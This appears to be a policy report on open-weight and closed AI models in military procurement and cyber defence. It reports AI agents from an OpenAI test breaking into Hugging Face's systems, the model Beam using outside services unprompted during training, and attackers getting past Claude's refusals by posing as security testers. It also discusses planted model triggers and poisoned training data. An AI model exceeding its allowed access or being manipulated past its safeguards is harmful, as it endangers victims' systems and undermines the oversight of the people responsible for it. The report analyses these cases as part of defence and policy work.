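Other companies also had limits in early 2026. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that OpenAI was taking part in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, but only to translate voice commands into digital instructions. Its bid excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. A senior official was confident that two other leading developers would accept all lawful uses, but people familiar with the talks thought this was far from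 certain. DW reported that by May the Pentagon had signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Reflection AI.

### What open weights would have changed

The Pentagon could have avoided most of its problems with Anthropic by downloading an open-weight model, but a closed model on better terms would have solved many of them too.

| The Pentagon's concern | Closed model made to its requirements | Downloaded open-weight model |
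|---|---|---|
| The contract forbids a lawful use | The Pentagon negotiates an "all lawful uses" term | A permissive licence allows the use |
| The model refuses orders | The developer trains it to refuse less | The Pentagon retrains it |
| The supplier shuts it down remotely | The Pentagon runs it on its own network | The Pentagon runs it on its own network |
| A new version contains a planted fault | The Pentagon keeps the old version, or demands the training data and audits the new one | The Pentagon keeps the old version, but usually can't get the training data |
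| The supplier stops cooperating | The installed copy works, if the contract allows its continued use, but there are no new versions | The copy works, but the developer may not publish a successor |

Claude Gov already gave the Pentagon most of what it needed to prevent remote interference. A static copy on a government network also appears to meet the demand for control in President Trump's June memorandum, whether or not anyone else can download the model.

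Open weights would have made the biggest difference to trained refusals. The Pentagon's engineers could probably remove them by retraining the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and they wouldn't have to tell a company why. But the developer of a commissioned model has the original training data, so it can check more thoroughly whether the change has caused other faults.

Being able to download a good model also strengthens a buyer's bargaining position, because a supplier can demand less when it knows the customer has an acceptable alternative. This matters only moderately to the United States, which has several rich companies competing for its contracts, but much more to a small country.

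All of this assumes that the army's control makes a system safe. Anthropic's refusal gave some protection to Americans whose records the government wants to search, though it was weak because the Pentagon could change supplier. The developer of a downloaded model can't offer even that, because the government doesn't need its agreement to use the model. People who worry about surveillance would then have to rely on Congress and the courts, and Amodei complained that the law had not caught up.

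## Open-weight models on Pentagon classified networks

After its break with Anthropic, the Pentagon looked for other models to run on its classified networks. On 1 May 2026 it announced agreements with a group of AI companies, two of which develop open-weight models: Nvidia and Reflection AI. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, called open source "a new effort here at the department". The Pentagon can choose among several well-funded suppliers of closed models, so its experience helps show what open weights add for a buyer that has alternatives.

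### The May 2026 agreements

The Pentagon's first press release listed seven companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Oracle joined a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), so some reports count seven and others eight. The final announcement from the War Department, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists all eight and allows "lawful operational use".

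The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which handle information classified up to secret, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. Officials said the models would help combine data, understand situations and make decisions. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear how the department would use them.

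The announcement was also less definite than it seemed. Some companies were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon gave no amounts or start dates. TechSpot pointed out that Reflection had not yet released a model, so in its case, at least, the Pentagon had approved a supplier rather than a model that anyone could test.

### What the companies have released since

Nemotron is a family of models that Nvidia designed for AI agents. On 30 June Palantir, a software company with many military customers, introduced a system that lets US agencies run Nemotron on air-gapped networks. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights. *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, said customers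 were already using the models. Karp's company sells the system, and his statement doesn't establish which agencies use the models or for what.

Reflection announced its first model, Beam, on 5 October and published the weights on 16 October. Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion for each token, which makes it cheaper to run. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) compares it with the leading Chinese open-weight models. On a test of command-line work, Beam scored 80.1, slightly below GLM-5.2 (81.0) and well below Kimi K3 (88.3) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (90.6). On a software-engineering test, Beam scored 44.4, compared with 74.2 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A US government department that won't use Chinese models may therefore have to use a weaker one, at least for programming.

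Reflection says that Beam needs only a third to a quarter as much computing power as GLM-5.2 for similar results on hard reasoning tests. This would matter to a military unit with a few servers and no connection to a data centre. But Reflection estimated the figure by doubling the number of active weights and multiplying by the average number of tokens in an answer. GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active weights, according to CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models*, so each of its tokens takes about 1.7 times as much computing as one of Beam's. The rest of the claimed saving has to come from Beam's answers being about half as long. The formula also leaves out the computing needed to read the prompt, which would be most of the total when an intelligence analyst gives a model 300 pages and wants one paragraph back.

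### What the Pentagon uses

The models known to have replaced Claude are closed. In September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, including all the work on Maven, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic and gave no test results, so his account is weak evidence about quality, but it shows which models the military was using.

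There doesn't seem to be any public report of Nemotron or Beam doing a particular job on a classified network, though such work could easily be secret. Seven months after the agreements, the public evidence for open-weight models on these networks consists of permission to use them and a supplier's statement that customers are using them.

More is known about unclassified work. Vincent reported that GenAI.mil first offered Google's Gemini and added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives examples of how soldiers use AI but doesn't name the models. An agent built with the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and a chatbot helps recruiters work out which waiver an applicant needs. These office tasks are very different from choosing a target, and a modest model could probably do some of them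 well.

### Jensen Huang's claim

The day before the Pentagon's announcement, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, released a podcast interview with Nvidia's chief executive, *Jensen Huang on Generative Computing, Re-industrialization, & Physical AI* (2026). The interview covered why open source matters for national security, and TechSpot quotes Huang as saying, "Safety and security is frankly enhanced with open-source." He made a similar case in July, when he shared an open letter from 25 companies (Fortune, 2026).

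Huang gave some of his reasons in an interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). He suggested that outside researchers can inspect open models, expose their weaknesses and build defences. He warned that a world with one model would have "one single point of attack". He also rejected the idea that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing a backdoor, saying that companies can customise the model and run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

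The first reason is partly right, though inspection finds fewer hidden faults than people tend to assume. The second is an argument for having several models. The Pentagon got that variety mostly from closed suppliers, and if every ministry downloaded Nemotron, they would all share its weaknesses. The point about sandboxes is right about spying, since a model on an air-gapped network can't send secrets to China, but a planted trigger works without an outside connection.

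Nvidia also has a large commercial interest in the argument. It sells the chips on which most of these models run, and a ministry that runs its own model has to buy or rent hardware. Huang told Axios that "free AI should be great for chips". The host of Nvidia's podcast said that Nemotron is central to the company's strategy for building computing infrastructure and getting more people to adopt AI. Nvidia has also invested in Reflection, the other open-weight developer in the May agreements.

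None of this makes Huang wrong, but a more careful statement from Nvidia is a better guide for a defence ministry than his slogan. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia wrote that real safety depends on the whole system around an agent, including its permissions, logs and testing, and "not just on whether model weights are open or closed".

### The buyer's case from 2024

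In 2024, before the Pentagon had much experience with any of these models, the think tank CSIS made a more detailed argument for military buyers in *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*. CSIS asked how limits on publishing weights would affect the Pentagon as a customer. It called its evidence preliminary and did not estimate how much money open models would save.

Training a leading model costs so much that a few companies could dominate the market, as happened in American shipbuilding and aircraft manufacturing. CSIS thought open models could keep more suppliers in business and give the government more bargaining power.

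Michael partly agreed with this in September, when he said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of any quarrel with its supplier. But the alternatives on Maven were ChatGPT and Grok, which are both closed. Reflection's history also suggests that openness doesn't make it cheap to enter the market. The company has raised about $4.7 billion, according to Mynavi News' *米Reflection、オープンウェイトAI「Beam」発表 中国製モデルに推論効率で挑む* (2026), and used 10,500 of Nvidia's advanced chips for four weeks in one stage of Beam's training.

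CSIS's argument about maintenance was more convincing. The US Army once turned down a helicopter bid that was $3.6 billion cheaper because the bidder had not fully met the Army's requirements for an open design. It chose a company that handed over the technical data so that others could maintain the aircraft. Similarly, a ministry that has a model's weights can dismiss the contractor that adapted the model and hire another to retrain it. A closed developer is unlikely to give its weights to a competitor for this purpose.

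The Palantir arrangement appears to offer this freedom, because agencies keep the weights they have trained. But if an agency has also built its databases, user permissions and daily routines around Palantir's software, leaving could still be very expensive.

CSIS argued that the Pentagon could run open models on its own computers without having to certify an outside developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss was an early test. Lilt, which translates foreign material for the US military, needs software that works without the internet, so it couldn't use OpenAI's closed models. Lilt told *WIRED* in November 2025 that gpt-oss could run offline but had disappointing limits. The model handled only text, while analysts also work with images and audio, and it was weak in some languages.

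Local deployment worked, but the model OpenAI chose to publish lacked abilities the customer wanted. Closed models like Claude Gov can also run on classified networks, so open weights are most useful here to small contractors like Lilt, for which the leading closed developers may not set up such deployments.

A local network also doesn't stop its own users from learning secrets through the model. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gave MeriTalk a hypothetical example in which a model reads maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans. If a user asked which units will have trouble in the next 60 days, the model could produce an assessment of military weakness that no single document contains. The risk would be the same with an open or a closed model.

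**Adaptation to military tasks.** CSIS expected users to retrain open models for specialised work that large companies neglect. EdgeRunner AI, an American start-up that makes assistants for soldiers, retrained the smaller gpt-oss model on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. It reported in October 2025 that the retrained model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of its tests, which covered combat, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge.

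That is impressive for a model small enough to run on a good laptop, and it is the strongest public evidence for CSIS's position. But EdgeRunner built both the model and the tests, and like ChatBIT's tests, these probably favour a model trained on similar material. A better test would have soldiers who don't work for the company use both models on real tasks.

In a Federal News Network commentary, Roslyn Layton goes further than CSIS and argues that open weights let the government enforce rules of engagement. This claim seems too strong. Engineers can train a model to follow such rules and measure how often it does, but they can enforce the rules only by controlling what the model is connected to and who must approve its proposals.

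### Running an open-weight model on an air-gapped network

If a defence ministry uses Beam to summarise intelligence reports on an air-gapped network, it can download the weights for free, but it has to do a lot of work that a supplier would otherwise do.

The ministry first has to check that it has the right files. A developer can publish a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash, so the ministry calculates the hash of its own copy and compares the two. It should get the developer's hash through a separate channel, or check a digital signature, because someone who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash next to it. A match proves only that nobody has altered the file since the developer published it. Files in some older formats can also run hidden commands when a computer opens them, so the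 ministry should accept only formats that store plain numbers.

*Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a release that includes several compressed versions of Beam, a small second model that drafts answers for Beam to check, and code that speeds up the calculations. An attacker could tamper with any of these, so checking a single file is not enough.

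Next, the ministry tests the version it intends to run. At 16 bits per weight, Beam's 501 billion weights take up about 1,000 gigabytes. Compressing them to 4 bits reduces that to about 250, which requires far fewer chips but makes the answers somewhat worse, so published scores for the full version don't show how well the compressed one works. The testers need real reports in the languages the ministry uses, and should include some that an enemy has written to mislead the model.

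They should also watch how the model uses tools. Help Net Security reports that once Beam had web access during training, it began consulting other language models and document-reading services, though nobody had set it that task. It couldn't reach those services from an air-gapped network, but it might try other systems inside that network. The ministry can limit this with a sandbox such as Nvidia's OpenShell. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* (Delgado, 2026) describes OpenShell as running agents under strict security controls.

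If the model isn't good enough, the ministry can fine-tune it on its own reports. The new weights may then contain fragments of those reports, so the ministry has to classify them at the same level as the most secret report it used. It may be safer to leave the weights unchanged and let the model search a database that shows each officer only what they have permission to read.

A fine-tuned model also has to be tested again. Suppose the original model answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly and the fine-tuned one answers 930. The fine-tuned model may have corrected 50 old mistakes and made 20 new ones. If the new mistakes are spread evenly, the ministry will probably accept them, but it shouldn't if most of them involve confusing hospitals with barracks. The testers have to compare the answers one by one, because the totals don't show which answers changed. Reflection has published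 tools for measuring how fine-tuning changes Beam's abilities and safeguards, which should make the work easier.

Patching is harder on an isolated network. The software that runs the model will have ordinary security flaws, and after one becomes public, the ministry's copy stays vulnerable until an official brings the patch onto the network by hand. Fixing a fault in the model itself usually requires new weights, so the ministry's engineers have to repeat their fine-tuning and tests. They should keep the old version in case the new one is worse.

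Finally, someone has to answer for failures. Reflection released Beam under the Apache 2.0 licence, without any warranty. If Beam leaves a warning out of a summary and soldiers die, the ministry can't expect Reflection to pay or even investigate. The ministry needs an official who approves each version, records of what changed, and a person with authority to switch the model off. It can pay a contractor to take on some of these duties, but the state remains legally responsible.

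### The same network with a closed model

A closed model needs most of the same work, but the supplier can do more of it.

| Task | Open-weight model | Closed model installed by its supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the files | The ministry checks its download, including any copies that others have converted | The ministry checks a delivery that comes straight from the supplier |
| Test | The ministry can examine the weights and run any test it likes | The ministry can test the answers, and sees more only if the contract allows it |
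| Adapt | The ministry's engineers or any contractor it hires | The supplier, or the ministry within limits set by the contract |
| Retest | The ministry, often without knowing the original training data | The ministry, with help from a supplier that has the training data |
| Patch | The ministry watches for repairs and may have to write its own | The supplier prepares repairs, and the ministry installs them |
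| Answer for failures | The ministry, unless a contractor agrees to share the cost | The ministry for how it used the model, and the supplier for what it promised |

The closed arrangement looks safer for a ministry with few AI engineers, as long as it trusts the supplier and has a good contract, because the supplier will be obliged to fix faults. The ministry can fix an open-weight model without permission, but this helps little if nobody on its staff knows how.

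Buyers of closed models still have to test them. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT only for unclassified work, and only after months of security tests.

Suppliers of open-weight and closed models also differ in how they can restrict use. TechSpot reports that several of the companies in the May agreements have said their technology won't be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Suppliers of closed models can use the same contract terms and trained refusals as Anthropic. The Apache licence doesn't prohibit these uses, so Reflection could hold the Pentagon to a prohibition only through a separate agreement.

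### Training data and Nemotron

A ministry with Beam's weights still doesn't know exactly what data Beam was trained on. According to Mynavi News, Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens selected from the web, public data and licensed private collections. The planned release included the weights, a technical report and software, but not the training data.

So the ministry can't search the training data for poisoned documents. It also can't tell whether a public test measures Beam's ability or its memorization of the questions, which may have been in that data. If Beam gives odd answers about a certain country, the ministry can't check what the training data included about that country, or whether some of it was enemy propaganda. If Beam is weak on a subject, the ministry can't tell whether the cause is too few training examples, which adding more might fix, or something else.

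Nemotron is unusual because Nvidia publishes much of its training data. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, lists several of the datasets, including examples of reasoning and programming, practice tasks for training by trial and error, and human ratings of answers. A ministry can check whether the published data contains its test questions. It can also remove suspicious examples and repeat part of the training to see whether a fault disappears. In this respect Nemotron is much closer to an open-source model than Beam or gpt-oss, and it is the best support for Huang's claim.

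Even so, there are limits to what the buyer can learn. Nvidia said it would release all the training data for Nemotron 3 that it had the right to redistribute, which implies that some of it stays private. These datasets are also too large for anyone to read. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 100,000 years to read as much text as Beam was trained on. Testers have to search with software, which works best when they already suspect something. A published dataset also doesn't prove that the developer used only that data, and most ministries couldn't afford to repeat the whole training to find out.

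American procurement rules may lead suppliers to disclose more. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates for language models to enforce President Trump's order against political bias in AI. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that contractors must give the department enough information to judge whether a model complies. How much they can provide will depend on their relationship with the developer, so a company that only downloaded a model may have little to pass on. The White House rules behind the templates exempt national-security systems but encourage agencies to apply the rules to those systems where practicable.

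Buyers will also have to check each version of Nemotron separately, because a ministry that wants to examine the training data needs the data for the model it is about to install. The collections that Interconnects lists go up to Nemotron 3, from December 2025, but by December 2026 Nvidia was promoting Nemotron 4 Super.

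## Open-weight models in cyberattack and defence

In July 2026, AI agents running on closed models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security staff had to choose a model for the investigation during the emergency, and they used an open-weight one from China. People who worry about open weights usually expect attackers to use the open model. CrowdStrike reported a case much closer to that in October.

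### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) says the agents got in through the systems that process datasets and spread to several groups of servers over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets and login details. The company found no sign that they had altered the public models on its website, which mattered because a tampered model could reach everyone who downloaded it.

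At that point Hugging Face didn't know whose model was behind the attack. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the attack had come from one of its own tests. According to Fortune (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. Keeping the weights private didn't prevent this attack. Providers check accounts to catch dangerous customers, but here the developer was running the models itself.

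The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 actions and needed to work out what the agents had done, which login details they had touched and which activity was only a decoy. They first sent the material to leading closed models through their developers' online services. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, so the providers' safeguards blocked them. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

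A later Hugging Face report identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* suggests that the closed models wouldn't process any of the investigators' data, but Fortune quotes Hugging Face as saying the models "refused a large part of that work". Even a partial refusal is a serious problem in an investigation, because the blocked entries may be needed to explain the rest.

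Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and the logs stayed on its network. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the company used a compressed version of the model, and that AI helped it rebuild the timeline, decode the attackers' hidden instructions and list the login details at risk. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

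This is good evidence that a local open-weight model can be useful in an emergency, but Hugging Face is almost the only source for how well GLM-5.2 did, and its disclosure gives no error rate. The company also runs the main website for sharing open models, so the story is good for its business, though it wrote that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

The Chinese model GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand the break-in but didn't stop it. Hugging Face says that a separate AI-assisted system raised the alarm, and mentions GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis. According to noze, nobody connected the warnings while the attack was running. Some accounts give GLM-5.2 too much credit, including an early article by Fortune (2026), which said that Hugging Face had used it to detect the attack.

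Giving the logs to any model carried some risk because they could have contained a hijacking attack, though GLM-5.2 resisted such attacks fairly well in CAISI's tests. The model could also have missed a stolen password. Hugging Face reduced the risk from this by starting to replace more login details than the known damage required.

A smaller company might struggle to copy this response. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Forkast, so even at 4 bits per weight it takes up about 370 gigabytes. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for victims without expensive servers, and another replied that four of Nvidia's small "Spark" computers could run GLM-5.2. Either way, a company would need the machines and the model ready before an attack.

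### What DeepSeek did for Vapor Panda

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks by a group linked to China that used DeepSeek and another commercial model, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify. Over 11 days from 17 October, the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms. Earlier, in July, Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) reported that a Chinese-speaking attacker had used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia.

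DeepSeek ran inside ARTEX, a program that gives a language model hacking tools, divides the job among several agents and keeps a shared record of what they find. People chose the targets and goals and gave instructions at important points, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The model chose which commands to run, and when one route failed, the agents tried another. They processed about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion, far more text than a human team could read.

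The model mainly added speed and persistence. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that hackers working by hand typically gave up to 40 commands an hour, and that with ARTEX the number could exceed 1,500 (Kapko, 2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*). Agents can waste a lot of commands, so the group didn't necessarily break into nearly 40 times as many networks. But according to CrowdStrike's report, quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, ARTEX probably let one operator handle more targets at once than manual work would allow.

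Meyers also said that the attacks showed nothing new apart from their speed and scale. In one of them, DeepSeek used an opening that the human operator had supplied. The operator gave the agents a 2022 file from a Greek government body, containing security keys that the body had probably not replaced in the four years since.

The number of victims is uncertain. Kapko's headline figure of 140 compromised targets comes from CrowdStrike's statement that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed evidence supporting "moderate confidence" of a break-in. Help Net Security reports that activity after a break-in was confirmed at nine organisations. Nine is the safer minimum, but 140 may be closer to the full extent of the campaign.

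Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the news story it draws on cites confirmation from a government or a victim. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and was also advising OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. However, the company recovered transcripts of the agents at work, which are unusually direct evidence of what the model did.

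The group may not have needed an open-weight model. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. It is also unclear whether the group ran DeepSeek on its own machines or paid for an online service. If it paid, it was an ordinary customer of a hosted model, and DeepSeek could have read its prompts and closed its account.

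The best evidence for why attackers choose DeepSeek comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm that has obtained hackers' scripts and records. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* quotes its chief analyst, Charles Li, as saying that DeepSeek was fairly powerful and had "very low cyber guardrails". Hackers also wanted Western models but found their safeguards much harder to bypass. Other researchers mentioned DeepSeek's low running costs and the ability to customise it. Of these reasons, only customisation clearly depends on having the weights, since a hosted model can also be cheap and poorly protected.

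The developer of ARTEX withdrew its code in October because of misuse, but iTnews reports that copies still circulate, including a paid edition. The same article quotes a Google researcher who had seen no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement. His statement is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's description of an attack driven "end to end" by autonomous agents, unless he meant only hacking by criminals and spies.

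### The espionage campaign that used Claude

Hackers have also used closed models for espionage. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

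Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. By then the group behind the activity had already broken into a small number of its targets. Closing the accounts could limit further attacks but not recover stolen information.

Anthropic was the main source for this account, and some security researchers complained that it had published too few technical details for others to verify its claims. Anthropic did report a weakness in Claude, which sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its work.

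The group got past Claude's refusals by presenting its requests as legitimate security testing. Claude helped attackers it should have refused, the opposite of the mistake that later frustrated Hugging Face. In both cases, the same requests could have come from an attacker or a defender. Stricter safeguards would have stopped more attackers in 2025 but also blocked more investigators in 2026.

Banning attackers is also less effective when they have another model ready. In June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found a campaign in which Chinese hackers used both Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro against governments and financial firms. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the hackers used the models to rework attack code and create fake web pages. If Anthropic had closed their accounts, they could probably have moved at least some of the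 work to DeepSeek.

### If the model runs on the attackers' machines

Anthropic could connect attacks on separate organisations because they all passed through its service. If the group had used an open-weight model on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no records to examine. The organisations would have had to notice the attacks themselves or hear from someone else who had.

| | Closed model on the developer's service | Open-weight model on a hosting company's service | Open-weight model on the attackers' machines |
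|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the prompts | The developer | The hosting company, if it keeps records | Only the attackers, unless they expose a server |
| Who can connect the victims | The developer, from its accounts | The hosting company, from its accounts | Investigators who compare evidence from several victims |
| What a victim can see | Activity on its own network | Activity on its own network | Activity on its own network |
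| Who can cut off the model | The developer | The hosting company, though the attackers can move elsewhere | Nobody, unless the authorities seize the machines |

A provider that can read prompts helps only if it looks for misuse and acts on what it finds. A Chinese hosting company might not act against hackers working for the Chinese state. Attackers who rent computers to run a model may also leave payment records, even if the rental company can't see their prompts.

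Investigators can still learn a lot without the provider's help. Help Net Security describes a smaller campaign, reported by Kaspersky, in which the model ran on the attackers' server and the program on the victim's computer contained no AI. The attackers broke in by hand, spent about a day exploring and then went quiet for two weeks. They took over the main administrator accounts within three to four days of installing the agent. Kaspersky reconstructed this timeline and found signs that the operators spoke Chinese, but it couldn't link them to a known group.

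CrowdStrike learned much more about Vapor Panda because the group's control server intermittently exposed its files and transcripts. If the group had secured the server, victims might still have noticed commands arriving faster than a person could type them. That speed would have suggested an AI agent but not shown which model it used.

### What a few months' delay is worth

Closed models have usually gained hacking abilities before open-weight ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. AISI estimated in July 2026 that closed models were four to seven months ahead of the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests a similar gap.

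These estimates depend on which tasks the testers choose, what tools they give the models and how long they let the models work. A practice network may also have nobody defending it, and success there is then weak evidence that a model could attack a company whose staff are watching. The gap may widen again if Chinese developers reduce their models' hacking abilities before releasing them, as some have tried to do.

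The lag is also between the best models, and attackers often use cheaper ones. The researchers NDTV quotes had recorded no attacks using Kimi K3, which is more powerful than DeepSeek's models, and believed it was too expensive for hackers to run. Vapor Panda did a lot of damage with familiar methods, so defenders shouldn't assume they are safe during the lag.

The delay can still be very useful. Suppose that at the start of January a closed model helps a software company find a serious flaw on 10,000 of its customers' servers. The company issues a repair at the start of February, and customers install it on half of the remaining servers each month. If an open-weight model can find the flaw four months after the closed model did, 1,250 servers are still vulnerable, compared with about 156 if it takes seven months.

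Delaying the publication of weights by an extra three months would therefore remove about seven-eighths of the remaining targets, if customers keep installing the repair at a steady rate. But the Greek government body had probably left its keys unchanged for four years, so no plausible delay would have protected it.

This benefit also depends on defenders being able to use the closed model for security work. A model that refuses to examine attack code gives them little advantage, however far ahead it is.

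### Verified access for defenders

One possible solution is verified access, in which the provider checks a customer's identity and type of work, then lets approved defenders make requests that it would block from others. The provider can still keep records and close accounts. OpenAI began such a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026.

When a provider verifies its users, it no longer has to guess their purpose entirely from the text of their requests. Suppose defenders send 10,000 requests to analyse attack code and attackers send 100. A filter that blocks 10% of the defenders' requests and 90% of the attackers' will stop 90 harmful requests, but also 1,000 legitimate ones. If the provider verifies the people behind 8,000 of the defenders' requests and, by mistake, 10 of the attackers', and exempts those requests from the filter, it will block only 200 legitimate requests,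 but 19 harmful ones will get through instead of 10.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the extra nine requests allow. Helping someone understand an old piece of malicious code may do little harm, but helping them break into a new system could do a lot. The provider could therefore allow more kinds of analysis than of attack, and monitor verified accounts in case someone steals one. It would also have to verify customers again when they change jobs.

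Verified access could have solved Hugging Face's problem with refusals if the company had enrolled before the attack and the programme covered this kind of analysis. It would have been much less useful if the company had needed to apply that weekend. Hugging Face would also have had to send the logs and stolen login details outside its network, unless the provider had installed the model there.

If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's service, it would also have sent evidence of the attack to the developer of the models that carried it out, which nobody at the company could have known when the investigation began. That might have helped OpenAI recognise its own agents sooner. But investigators usually want to keep evidence away from a possible suspect, and a local model lets them do that.

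The provider of a closed model also decides who counts as a defender. A well-known American security company will have little trouble proving what it does, but an independent researcher or a small company abroad may find it harder. They can use a downloaded model without asking for permission, though attackers can do the same.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. This seems right even for organisations with verified access to better closed models. They could use the closed model to find flaws in their software during the months when it is ahead, and the local one for investigations that involve secrets or work the closed model's provider won't allow.

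## Kimi K3 and the attempts to restrict open weights

Hosted models can refuse attackers, but this matters less if attackers can download a model that is nearly as good. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best closed ones. In 2024, when open-weight models were much weaker, NTIA had advised the US government against restricting them. After K3, American officials threatened measures against Chinese models, and by the autumn the Chinese government and several Chinese developers were setting their own limits.

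### A near-frontier model to download

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July through its own service only, then published the weights later that month. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2, and uses 104 billion of them for each token. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* notes that K3 isn't fully open source, because Moonshot withheld the complete training data and parts of the training process.

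In Moonshot's own tests, K3 performed close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and beat them in a few cases. AKE Group, a consultancy, reports that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks, behind those two. That is a strong result for a downloadable model, but public tests tend to overstate the abilities of open-weight models. In October, Epoch AI still estimated that they were six to seven months behind closed models in hacking.

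K3 is also very hard to run. The download is 1.56 terabytes, so just holding the weights takes about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on one. A government or a large company can manage that, but most others would have to pay a cloud company to run K3 for them.

Moonshot wanted a share of that business. Its licence lets anyone use K3 internally for free, but a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement to sell access to the model. Graham and Xu point out in *Kimi's Tightrope* that nearly every cloud company exceeds this threshold, and that the new source of revenue exposes Moonshot to American regulation. The US government can't recall the weights, but it could forbid Amazon or Microsoft from signing a contract with Moonshot.

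### What Washington considered

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot in a social-media post of breaking American export rules. According to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026), he said the company had used restricted Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", and had distilled Anthropic's Fable on a large scale while switching access methods to avoid detection. Moonshot didn't respond at first and later denied the distillation. No detailed evidence for the accusations seems to be public.

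Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for ‘Open’ AI* reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. In 2025, officials considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. The Week's *AI: China’s ‘open-weight’ models might be the future* cites an Axios report that K3 had revived such ideas.

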